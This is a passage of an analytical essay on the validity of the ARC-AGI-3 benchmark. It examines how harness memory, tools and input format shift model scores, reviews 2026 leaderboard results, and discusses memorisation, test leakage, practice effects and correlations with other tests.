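One practical check is whether the same games are hard for people and models. If people struggle with bp35 and find r11l easy, while models of similar overall ability do the reverse, the two groups are probably relying on different abilities. The check needs models in the middle of the scale, because a model that completes every game shows no differences in difficulty. It also needs a sensible sample of models, but Jung and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a language model should count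 as one individual or a population, or what would count as individual differences between models.

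## How memory, tools and input format change the score

People playing ARC-AGI-3 at the testing centre could remember what they were thinking when they pressed the previous key, but a language model has access only to what its harness passes back from earlier turns. The same model can therefore play with a good memory or a very poor one. The harness also determines whether the model can run code and whether it receives the game as a picture or as rows of numbers.

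### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize never reports public-game scores on its official leaderboard, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so the official scores below come from the semi-private set. Until September, it had one official test condition, a minimal interface without tools. It now reports scores under two conditions. The Standard harness is also a minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for keeping reasoning and shortening long conversations.

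| Model | Month (2026) | Minimal interface | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of four models at launch, and the other three scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The minimal-interface scores for the last three models come from the news site Paktechstan's coverage of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score. It comes from an ARC Prize list that gives one score per model without naming the harness, and the listed scores for the other recent models in the table match their adapter results. The same list has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4%,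 and a reader cannot tell whether to compare that with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

Models improved a lot even without the adapter. The best score through a minimal interface rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. But a plot of each month's best score, regardless of harness, shows a jump of almost 70 points between July and September, and more than half of that jump comes from the new test condition.

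The harness also affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points with the minimal interface but trails it by 2.3 points with the adapter. Given the rough error estimates for 55 environments, the larger difference is probably real, while the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

News coverage tended to credit either the model or the harness for the score. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the harness mostly gives a model back its own earlier thinking. Similar settings took the older GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3% on the public games.

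### What the official harness deleted

OpenAI came across the memory problem in July, when it was trying to understand GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, yet it could hardly play these small puzzles. OpenAI looked through its attempts and found that the official harness was deleting much of what the model had worked out. Each turn went roughly like this:

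1. The harness sent the model the conversation so far, including the latest screen as text.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a short reply containing its next action.
3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

On turn 12, a model might work out in its private reasoning that one key rotates a block and that the block must match a pattern in the corner. If its reply contains only the next key press, on turn 13 it sees a list of moves and screens and has to work out the rule again. The standard prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could have saved the rule by writing it down, but Sol left only brief notes.

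The 175,000-character limit on old messages was also tight. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allowed at most 42 screens. The human baseline for an average public level is about 94 actions, so a model that needed that many would no longer have the start of the level in its message history by the halfway point.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's private reasoning stayed in the conversation and older messages were replaced with a summary, a method called compaction, instead of being deleted. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard.

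A gain of 25 points is far larger than the differences between repeat runs on these games. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on private games. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so the experiment shows that Sol's memory was the problem but not whether the lost reasoning or the lost history did more harm.

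### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
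| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score with the adapter, but with the Standard harness the best effort setting scored 45 points higher than the worst. The most likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, and thinking longer before each move lets it do so. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning can work out a rule once and then reuse it.

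GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was set to "none". If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had hardly any reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain must have come from how it handles the history. This is the best available clue to which of OpenAI's two settings matters more, though it concerns a different model and ARC Prize didn't design the test to answer that question.

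On the Standard harness, the model oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The 17.7-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce with 55 games, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With no reasoning effort, the model can't think in private, so it may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may think briefly in private, and the harness discards that thinking. ARC Prize could check this by comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings. If this explanation is right, the Standard harness partly measures where a model puts its reasoning.

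Remembering also reduced the cost, with every adapter run costing less than the Standard run at the same setting. In the 167 cases, across public and semi-private games, where the model solved a game at the same reasoning effort with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison leaves out nearly two thirds of the 480 possible cases (80 games at six settings), including all the games that the model could solve only with the adapter.

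### Harnesses that run code

A harness can also give a model tools or advice. The foundation tried this before launch by hiring researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with the Duke harness, compared with 0% without a harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

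The results on tr87 and bp35 don't show that success with a specially engineered harness fails to carry over to unseen games, although *ARC-AGI-3* takes them as clear evidence of this. Neither game was among the three the researchers worked with, so the harness seems to have carried over to tr87, where the score was 97.1%. The failure on bp35 may have had more to do with the game's difficulty, since few people finished it either. Separate averages for the three known games and the 22 unseen ones would be much better evidence, but the paper gives neither.

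The foundation's more general worry is reasonable, because a harness can contain the answers. To show this, it built a "Human Intelligence Harness" that replays recorded human solutions. This harness scores 95.3% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results on the public games, but replaying a recording doesn't take intelligence. Most harnesses provide more than a bare interface but less than a full solution, and it can be hard to tell how much of the strategy came from the people who built them.

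Memory and code are not enough by themselves, however. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness with both, to play the public games, and it scored 5.2% with Claude Opus 4.7. A few days earlier, DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working simulation of the game, had scored 38.1% and cost $18,000 to run. These scores are weak evidence of learning because developers can study the public games in advance, but they show that tools help little when a model can't work out what to do with them.

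The yearly competition is a better test of specially built systems because its games are hidden. Entries run on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, without internet access. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with 1.21% and the overall competition in December with 72.56%. Better open models account for some of that rise. Even so, a small team with one processor scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did through the Standard harness, although on a different set of games.

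Some harnesses supply memories from outside the run. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash that scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the same games. Such a score measures how well a model follows instructions, not how well it handles a game it has never seen. A harness that keeps only the model's own reasoning from one move to the next still tests how it handles a new game, because everything the model remembers comes from the game it is playing.

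Scaffolding of this kind also tends to end up inside the models. The launch paper cites chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first used it as a technique with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expected the best harness ideas to follow the same path. Keeping reasoning and compacting history have already done so. OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3, so they are much closer to o1's reasoning than to a recording of human play.

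### Is the grid itself the obstacle?

People see a vertical wall as a single line in a coloured picture. Models usually get the picture as rows of numbers, where the same wall is a series of identical numbers, each separated from the next by a whole row of other cells. A model has to recognise that these numbers form a wall before it can work out what the wall does.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that this is the main reason models do badly, and that planning matters much less. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with four kinds of input and the same prompt each time.

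| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| Picture, description and the ability to run Python | 6 |

The human baseline for this level is about ten actions. The difference between numbers and pictures is very large, but Banwait ran each version only once, with one model, on one easy level. In another test, the model failed a harder level of ls20 with screenshots alone, then finished it in six actions after reading a briefing. The briefing explained what each object was for and how the game worked, so the model got the rules as well as a clearer view of the game. Similarly, in DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly every game once it had a description of the rules. The ls20 result suggests that the model was bad at finding the rules, and it might have been bad at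 this even with perfect vision.

Banwait then compared nine ways of presenting a screen and scored them against an answer key written in advance. A plain text version earned 3 of 28 points. The best version, which combined a labelled map with computed facts and guesses about what each object does, earned 25 and needed about a tenth as much text. Some of the computed facts are purely perceptual, such as whether a path connects two objects. But guessing which object is the player or the goal is part of understanding the game. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop the system, those guesses were right between 6% and 50% of the time.

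Two runs of Banwait's agent on the public games, with a smaller open model, come closest to testing the whole idea. Average efficiency was 59.4% with the briefing off and 63.5% with it on. Single runs on these games can easily differ by that much, and other settings may also have differed. Banwait also says that wrong beliefs about what was on the screen caused 72% of the score lost on games where the agent got stuck. That figure depends on how one classifies mistakes. In the cd82 replay, for instance, Opus 4.7 saw correctly what the keys did and still missed the rule.

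The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, citing the Duke experiment. It argues that if Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game with the right harness, then neither reading the screen nor the interface format limited the model. But ARC Prize says elsewhere that the Duke harness has the model play by writing and running Python. A few lines of Python can list the objects on a screen or find every cell that changed since the last move. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get what it needs from the numbers with the help of a program, whereas the official test required the model to do so without one.

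OpenAI's experiment better supports the foundation's side, because Sol's score nearly tripled when its memory improved, even though it still received every screen as text. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% also supports that side, since ARC Prize says the adapter changes how reasoning and history are handled and mentions no change to the screens. Reading a grid of numbers can't be much of an obstacle for a model that completes almost every game. It may well have been one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% at launch, and for the smaller models in the competition, so both sides could be right about different models.

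The foundation designed the games to test reasoning and tried to keep perception easy, so any points a model loses because of the input format are construct-irrelevant variance. It could measure this loss by running a few mid-range models several times on the same games, with pictures in half the runs and numbers in the other half.

### Is managing memory part of general capability?

Memory is a harder case than perception, because remembering the right things is plausibly part of being intelligent. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness partly on that ground. The harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. This argument has some merit. A nurse ending a shift has to decide which facts the next nurse will need, and leaving out a patient's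 allergy is a serious mistake however well the nurse understood the case.

A single interface also makes scores easier to compare. If every developer chose its own settings, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a more generous set-up. Unlike the adapter, the Standard harness has visible notes, so anyone can read what the model carried forward.

Giving every model the same interface can still put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a harness that deletes it puts them in a situation they have rarely met. Models that normally write more in their visible replies would lose less. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the test had used an older type of software connection that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats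 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standardised approach avoids provider-specific settings for the sake of fairness.

OpenAI's argument is mainly about how people use its models. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, retain reasoning and use compaction by default, so a test without these features measures a product that hardly anyone uses. This argument is nearly decisive for a company choosing a model, but it is less persuasive about general capability, because a product can work well thanks to features that have little to do with how well the model learns. OpenAI also points out that every test measures a model together with a set of choices about software and prompts. The launch paper called the official condition "no harness", but even that condition included a choice to limit the history to 175,000 characters.

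#### What people were allowed

Schools have long faced a similar problem with test accommodations, which are changes to an exam for pupils with particular needs. Whether an aid is fair depends on the construct, as in Messick's example of communication in mathematics. Large print is fair in a maths exam because the exam is not meant to test eyesight. A calculator is fair in an exam on solving equations but not in one on mental arithmetic.

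Seeing who benefits from a change to a test helps show what was holding scores down. If extra time helps pupils with a reading disability and hardly anyone else, slow reading was probably the obstacle, but if it helps everybody, the exam was too rushed. In the table of models, the adapter raised scores by between 16 points (Fable 5.2) and 48 points (Gemini 4 Argon), so the minimal interface seems to have lowered every model's score a lot, and some far more than others. The spread could reflect a real difference in how well the models take notes, or how closely the interface resembles the one each developer trains for.

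The models' conditions can also be compared with those of the human testers. ARC Prize gave the testers no notepad and no way to run code, but they could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The Standard harness lets a model keep written notes but discards its reasoning after each action. With the adapter, the model can remember its reasoning but gets no code tools from ARC Prize, which is probably the closest of the available conditions to what people experienced. One difference is that the model can reread dozens of old screens exactly as they were, which the human testers couldn't do. ARC Prize also can't rule out extra help in either condition, because a developer could run tools behind its own interface without outsiders noticing.

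Researchers could also test people under the model's conditions, using a relay in which a different person makes each move and sees only the recent screens and any notes earlier players left. I would expect people to need many more actions than they did at the testing centre. The increase would come from repeatedly losing what earlier players had learned, not from a weaker ability to learn new games.

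#### Two kinds of forgetting

The answer may differ for the two things the July harness deleted. Chollet's definition counts experience again when a learner fails to absorb it and has to repeat it. But a model that works out a rule, then has to find it again because the harness deleted its reasoning, did not fail to absorb the rule. The extra actions lower its score but are weak evidence of how efficiently it learns. If the score is supposed to measure learning efficiency, deleting reasoning after every move adds a great deal of construct-irrelevant variance.

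Even with the adapter, a model can run out of room. No system can keep everything for ever, so on any long task it has to decide what to condense and what to drop. In OpenAI's version, the model could hold 175,000 tokens at a time, and an average public game takes people about 685 actions. At one screen per action and one token per cell, that is 2.8 million tokens, or 16 times what the model could hold. A model that takes as many actions as a person must therefore carry its understanding of the game through many summaries, and a bad summary will make it waste actions. A test of general capability should include this kind of memory management, and a high score with the adapter already requires some of it.

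The adapter score is therefore better evidence for the claim that a model learns new games efficiently. This matters most for low scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, part of its apparent distance from human performance came from the harness, so a reader who used the score to measure the remaining gap to general intelligence would have overestimated that gap.

The Standard score is still useful because it separates the leading models. Their Standard scores range from about 50% to 81%, whereas with the adapter they all score above 96%. Those differences would be useful to someone who needs a model to hand work over through written notes. For this reason, ARC Prize is right to publish both scores, clearly labelled, as long as people don't quote whichever number suits them.

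Two simple experiments would make the gap between the scores easier to interpret. ARC Prize could test each memory setting separately, with one run that keeps the reasoning but cuts the history and another that does the reverse. It could also add a sentence to the Standard prompt telling the model that its private reasoning will disappear and that it should write down every rule it finds. If GPT-6 Astra's score then rose from 62.7% to 90%, that would indicate that the model could already take good notes but needed to be told how much it depended on them.

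## Novelty and resistance to memorisation

An ARC-AGI-3 score can show how efficiently a model learns something new only if the games are new to it. But no game is new in every respect. A model that has never encountered a particular game will still have learned about doors, keys and mazes in training, and the people who supplied the human baseline knew about them too.

### What a model may have learned beforehand

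A model may have learned an environment's winning moves, its rules, the usual features of its family of games, or general habits of exploration.

| Learned in advance | Example | Effect on what the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The winning moves for each level | The score shows nothing about learning |
| Environment | What each key does in this game | The score shows planning, with little discovery |
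| Family | How ARC-AGI-3 games usually work | The score may overstate learning ability elsewhere |
| Habits of exploration | Changing one thing at a time and noting the result | Little harm, if the habits help with other tasks too |

The foundation's program for replaying recorded human moves scored 100% on the public games at launch, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. (The 95.3% on the community leaderboard may reflect later changes to the games.) The program never has to look at the screen, because the games are deterministic. Knowing the rules of an environment harms the test's validity almost as much as knowing the moves, because discovering the rules is a large part of the task.

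Knowledge of a family of games is harder to classify. Someone who has played a hundred of these games knows that the first level is a tutorial, that later levels build on earlier ones, and what buttons usually look like. Developers can also write such knowledge into a harness. Reki, which placed second for the competition's first milestone prize, has rules that ARC Prize describes as favouring clicks on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules save actions in grid games but would not help a system learn unfamiliar accounting software. If the score is supposed to indicate learning efficiency in general, the points these rules add are construct-irrelevant.

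Habits such as recording what each action did are useful in a laboratory as well as in a game, so they arguably belong to general capability. Such habits carry over to more kinds of task than knowledge of one family of games does, but a tester who uses only grid games cannot observe this difference.

The foundation calls preparation for the public games "task-specific overfitting" and preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general "domain-specific overfitting". It tries to keep both off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure what Chollet called developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Developers have known the format and 25 example games since the launch in March 2026, so only the individual private games can still be new to them.

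### How well the private sets protect the test

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' interfaces, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. It has more than four semi-private or fully private environments for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public environments are meant to show people the format.

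Keeping the games secret works well against stored answers. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) describes a competition entry that combined a search program with a cache of precomputed solutions. The paper gives the entry's score on the private games as 30%, but this is almost certainly a misreading of 0.30%, since the winner of the June milestone scored only 1.21%.

The designers also gave the private games a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap with the public ones, so tuning a system on the public games helps less. Banwait's agent averaged about 60% efficiency on the public games but scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden ones. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they weight levels differently and come from different test conditions. The developer who placed third in June also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

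This defence makes overfitting harder to detect. When public and private items are of the same kind, a system that does much better on the public ones has probably overfitted to them. In ARC-AGI-3 the two sets differ in kind, and the private games may be harder or suit the system less well, so a gap in scores no longer reveals overfitting. A few private games built to resemble the public ones would restore this check.

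#### The leak through the developer's interface

To test a model like GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has to send every game screen to OpenAI's servers, which send back the model's actions. OpenAI does not get the game's code, but it could in principle record each run and train later models on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same risk for the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

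Such a record shows only the levels the model reached, because a player must complete each level to see the next. OpenAI's models had reached only 7.8% by July, so records of their runs probably show few of the later levels, which account for most of the score. A leak of this kind therefore probably does not explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September.

OpenAI's computers have now processed winning moves for almost the whole semi-private set, because GPT-6 Astra completed nearly every game in six separate runs with the Provider Adapter. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on these moves, but accepting GPT-6.2's 100% score from November requires much more trust in the developer than accepting the September result did.

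The fully private set is safer because competition entries run offline and cannot send the games to anyone. Developers see only the scores, but they can still use them to choose between versions of a program. Suppose a team submits ten equally good versions and chance moves each score by about three points (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten scores will on average be 4.6 points too high. Teams made 98,208 submissions to the two 2026 competitions, so some such selection is likely unless the final ranking uses new games or new runs.

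### The novelty check

A pair of games fails the designers' similarity check if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

This threshold is very lenient. Suppose the solution programs for two games are 1,000 lines each and share 750 lines. A program for both games needs those 750 lines once and 250 more for each game, or 1,250 in total. That is 37.5% shorter than 2,000 lines, so the pair passes, even though three quarters of each solution is the same.

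The check can even miss a game that is entirely contained in another. Suppose the shortest possible solution to one game takes 1,500 lines and the shortest solution to another takes 500. The pair would fail only if a program of 1,000 lines or fewer solved both, but no program that short can solve the first game. If every solution were as short as possible, a pair could fail only if the two solutions were equally long and solving one game also solved the other. Real programs are rarely that short, so the check may catch more in practice. The 135 finished games form 9,045 pairs, and the foundation's paper does not say how many the designers compared.

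The games are also meant to differ from existing video games, but the program comparison covers only pairs of ARC-AGI-3 environments. Some resemblances to older games remain. For example, a model recognised something like peg solitaire in lf52. The designers' judgement may well have kept the games more varied than the formal check requires.

### Lookalike tasks and the warning from ARC-AGI-2

Private test items used to be a good defence against memorisation, because a model could not store answers it had never seen. The foundation believes this defence weakened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Part of its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received grids of numbers with a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC tasks use for those numbers.

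A model that assigned ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both 3 and 6 right once in 90 attempts. The colours are also unlikely to come from another common convention, since standard terminal codes make 3 yellow and 6 cyan. Gemini was almost certainly trained on ARC material and recognised the format, which is unsurprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019. The episode doesn't show that private tasks leaked, or how much familiarity with the format raised the model's score.

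The foundation's larger worry is that developers can prepare a model for a private test without seeing any of it:

1. A model generates new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
4. The developer trains the model on that reasoning and starts again.

If this were repeated millions of times, it could cover the space of possible tasks so densely that most private tasks would closely resemble one in the training data. The test would then measure recognition of familiar types of task more than adaptation to new ones.

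As a simplified example, suppose an interactive test has 40 game mechanics and each game combines three of them, giving 9,880 possible combinations. If a developer generates 20,000 games at random to train a model, they would cover about 87% of the combinations. Of 55 private games, about 48 would then use a combination the model had already practised, even without a leak. If the developer could think of only 20 of the 40 mechanics, at most 11.5% of the combinations would be wholly familiar, or about six of the 55 games. Using unusual mechanics in the private set therefore protects the test much better than secrecy alone.

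Games are harder to generate than grid puzzles, but this is no longer much of an obstacle. For *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) had AI agents write 28 new games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every level it played. Solutions are also easy to check because the game registers a win.

#### How much practice helps with unseen tasks

Lenton and colleagues also measured how far practice on some ARC tasks carries over to others. They gave AI systems a stream of 200 puzzles built from 25 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each task appeared eight times, each time with a new grid, so a system could reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. The systems incurred penalties for demonstrations and wrong answers. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on fresh puzzles from the same 25 tasks and on 100 tasks that were new to it. They compared its penalties with those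 of an identical system whose memory they had wiped before every puzzle.

| What Qwen3.5-9B carried over | Saving on familiar tasks | Saving on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A library of programs, one per task | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to the model's own weights | 57% | 29% |

The library helped only with tasks it already covered (the 3% could be chance). Training the weights made the model clearly better at tasks it had never seen, and training on a wider range of tasks helped more. Some of the improvement may have come from the training method, in which the model imitated a second model that had expert guidance. Even so, this is good evidence that practice on some tasks in a family can raise scores on unseen ones. The unseen tasks were all ARC tasks too, so the experiment cannot show whether the model became better at learning anything else.

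### Were the leading models trained on such games?

Nobody outside the companies can tell with confidence whether a model was trained on games similar to those in the test, because leading developers keep most of their training data secret. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra does not mention whether OpenAI trained the model on such games. Developers have a motive to do so, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores with their models in 2025.

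Models may have been exposed to the public games during training. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, this cannot be ruled out for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released after the games, and hiding a game's name would not stop a model from recognising its screen. *Schema* reports that models whose training data ended before the games' release score up to 30% on the public set with the basic harness, so moderate scores do not require exposure. Later models score higher, but they are also stronger in other ways, so comparing models by date alone cannot show how much exposure contributed.

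Opus 5.5's success on the 28 newly written games is more informative because those games did not exist during its training, so it could not have memorised them. It could still have drawn on knowledge of the same family of games, and the new games, which were written by AI, may be more conventional than those from the foundation's designers.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) suggests a way to estimate the effect of familiarity. It compares two official Pokémon games, *Red* and *Crystal*, with two fan-made versions, *Brown* and *Prism*, which play in much the same way but have far less written about them. Four models answered 100 factual questions about each game, and all of them knew much more about the official games. The models' playing results also differed much less from one another on the fan-made games than on the official ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill was therefore probably a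 difference in knowledge of famous games.

ARC Prize could make a similar comparison by changing the format of its games, for example by shuffling the colour numbers, turning the grid on its side, or replacing the square cells with hexagons. People would probably need a few more actions at most. A model whose score fell by 30 points would have been relying on the familiar format, whether it learned that format through deliberate training or by accident.

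Until someone does this, the foundation can only partly enforce the official leaderboard's exclusion of specially prepared systems. It can inspect the harness, but it has to rely on the developer's account of what went into the model.

### The 2026 competition result

The competition's entries are specially prepared, and ARC Prize lists them separately from general models as "purpose-built" systems. According to Paktechstan's article on the ARC Prize results, Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The score presumably comes from the 55 fully private games, which the foundation reserved for the competition, although the article does not name the test set.

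The article doesn't describe the winning method either. The team's June entry, The Duck, used the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and played by writing Python, but the team may have changed its approach since then. The model could view the screen as a picture, as text or in segments, and the harness dropped the oldest messages when space ran out. Tufa Labs reported that its handmade tools lowered the score, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see pictures.

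Frieder, whose agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, discloses more about a December system. It ran a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter open model, trained no weights on the test games and had no learned exploration policy. However, one of the submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. The abstract does not list the games or tasks used for that training. Frieder's 75.56% is higher than the winning score of 72.56%, so the final ranking probably used different games, runs or eligibility rules from the public leaderboard.

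RHAE cannot rank systems by generality when their developers have prepared them to different degrees, even if every game is secret. Tufa Labs' system, which fits on one processor, scored 72.56%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the Standard harness. Hardly anyone would conclude that Tufa Labs' system is more generally capable. The games and harnesses differed, and Tufa Labs could design its software for this one kind of task.

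The winning system may not be narrow, however. A language model that can write programs has many other abilities, and The Duck's harness contained little knowledge of the games. Preparation of this kind might mostly remove obstacles, as the Provider Adapter does for GPT-6 Astra. The static ARC tests offer clearer examples of narrow success. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the previous year's competition, which relied heavily on synthetic tasks, scored 24.03%.

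Chollet and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It learns each puzzle from scratch, using only that puzzle, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. CompressARC cannot have memorised anything, but it can only do grid puzzles. A test can therefore prevent memorisation without measuring general capability.

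ARC Prize requires prize-winning teams to publish their code under an open licence, so anyone can test how narrow Tufa Labs' winning system is by running it, unchanged, on hidden-rule games with a different format, such as the text games in DiG-bench. If it did well there, its competition score would be much better evidence of general learning ability. Researchers cannot examine GPT-6 Astra's preparation in this way, although its scores are the ones the official leaderboard presents as evidence about general intelligence.

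### Practice effects in people

Practice can also raise people's test scores without improving the underlying ability. Someone taking a second matrix test already knows that the pattern may run down the columns as well as along the rows. Practice can carry over to a different task, as when experience with MicroDYN helped people control the harder simulation Dynamis2. Hidden-rule tests, such as the card sorting test, are especially sensitive to practice because each is new to a person only once.

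The limit of one attempt per game prevented practice on the particular environment but not on the family. People attempted about nine games per session, so by the last one they had seen eight others with the same controls and the same progression from an easy first level. The foundation compares its official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, but only about one attempt in nine fits that description. (The study's reported totals would make it one in six.)

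Models get no such warm-up during the official test, because their notes last only for one environment. This makes the human baseline slightly strict for models in this respect. But a model trained on similar-looking games would have a far larger advantage over people. A person playing nine games per session would need more than 2,200 sessions to play 20,000 games.

ARC Prize could estimate the human practice effect by comparing people's action counts on the first and last games of a session. Outsiders can't do this because the released files don't link attempts by the same person. If people needed, say, 20% fewer actions by their ninth game, that would show how much an ordinary amount of knowledge of the game family helps.

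Psychologists often reduce differences in familiarity by giving everyone practice items before a test. ARC Prize could do the same for models by letting each one play the 25 public games and keep its notes, then testing it on private games with and without those notes. A large gain from the notes would suggest that the model had started with little knowledge of this family of games and could learn from practice. A small gain would be harder to interpret, because the model might already have had the practice, or it might be poor at using notes from one game in another. Lenton's group found the second problem in the smaller models it tested.

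## Agreement with other tests and with real work

A test made entirely of new games could still measure a skill that matters only in games. Inferring general capability from an ARC-AGI-3 score requires evidence that the score agrees with other tests of learning and predicts how well models do at real work.

### What agreement would look like

Suppose researchers gave a few dozen models four tests: ARC-AGI-3, some text games with hidden rules, a knowledge quiz, and a job in an unfamiliar office program, scored by how quickly the model stops making mistakes. If ARC-AGI-3 measures efficient learning, the correlations might look like these invented ones:

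| | ARC-AGI-3 | Text games | Knowledge quiz | Learning the office job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | .75 | .45 | .65 |
| Text games | .75 | – | .45 | .60 |
| Knowledge quiz | .45 | .45 | – | .40 |

Scores on the two kinds of game agree closely because both require the player to discover rules. This agreement is convergent evidence, and the games' weaker agreement with the quiz is discriminant evidence. A correlation of zero with the quiz would be surprising, because the network of human abilities that Freiesleben starts from predicts some correlation between any two mental abilities.

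The last column matters most. The quiz alone explains 16% of the variance in how fast models learn the job, and adding ARC-AGI-3 raises this to 44%, so the games add a lot of information.

If every correlation in the table were .80, the games would agree with each other even more closely, and ARC-AGI-3 would predict the job better. But the quiz alone would explain 64% of the variance, and adding ARC-AGI-3 would raise this only to 71%, so high correlations are weak evidence for a test if everything else correlates just as highly.

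### A general factor in models' scores

AI models' scores tend to correlate across very different tests. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that could account for the correlations. Psychologists used it to derive *g*, the general factor in human intelligence.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. One general factor explained about two thirds of the variance, and a narrower factor combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

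Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. The distinction matters a great deal under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a slow learner can achieve a lot with enough training data.

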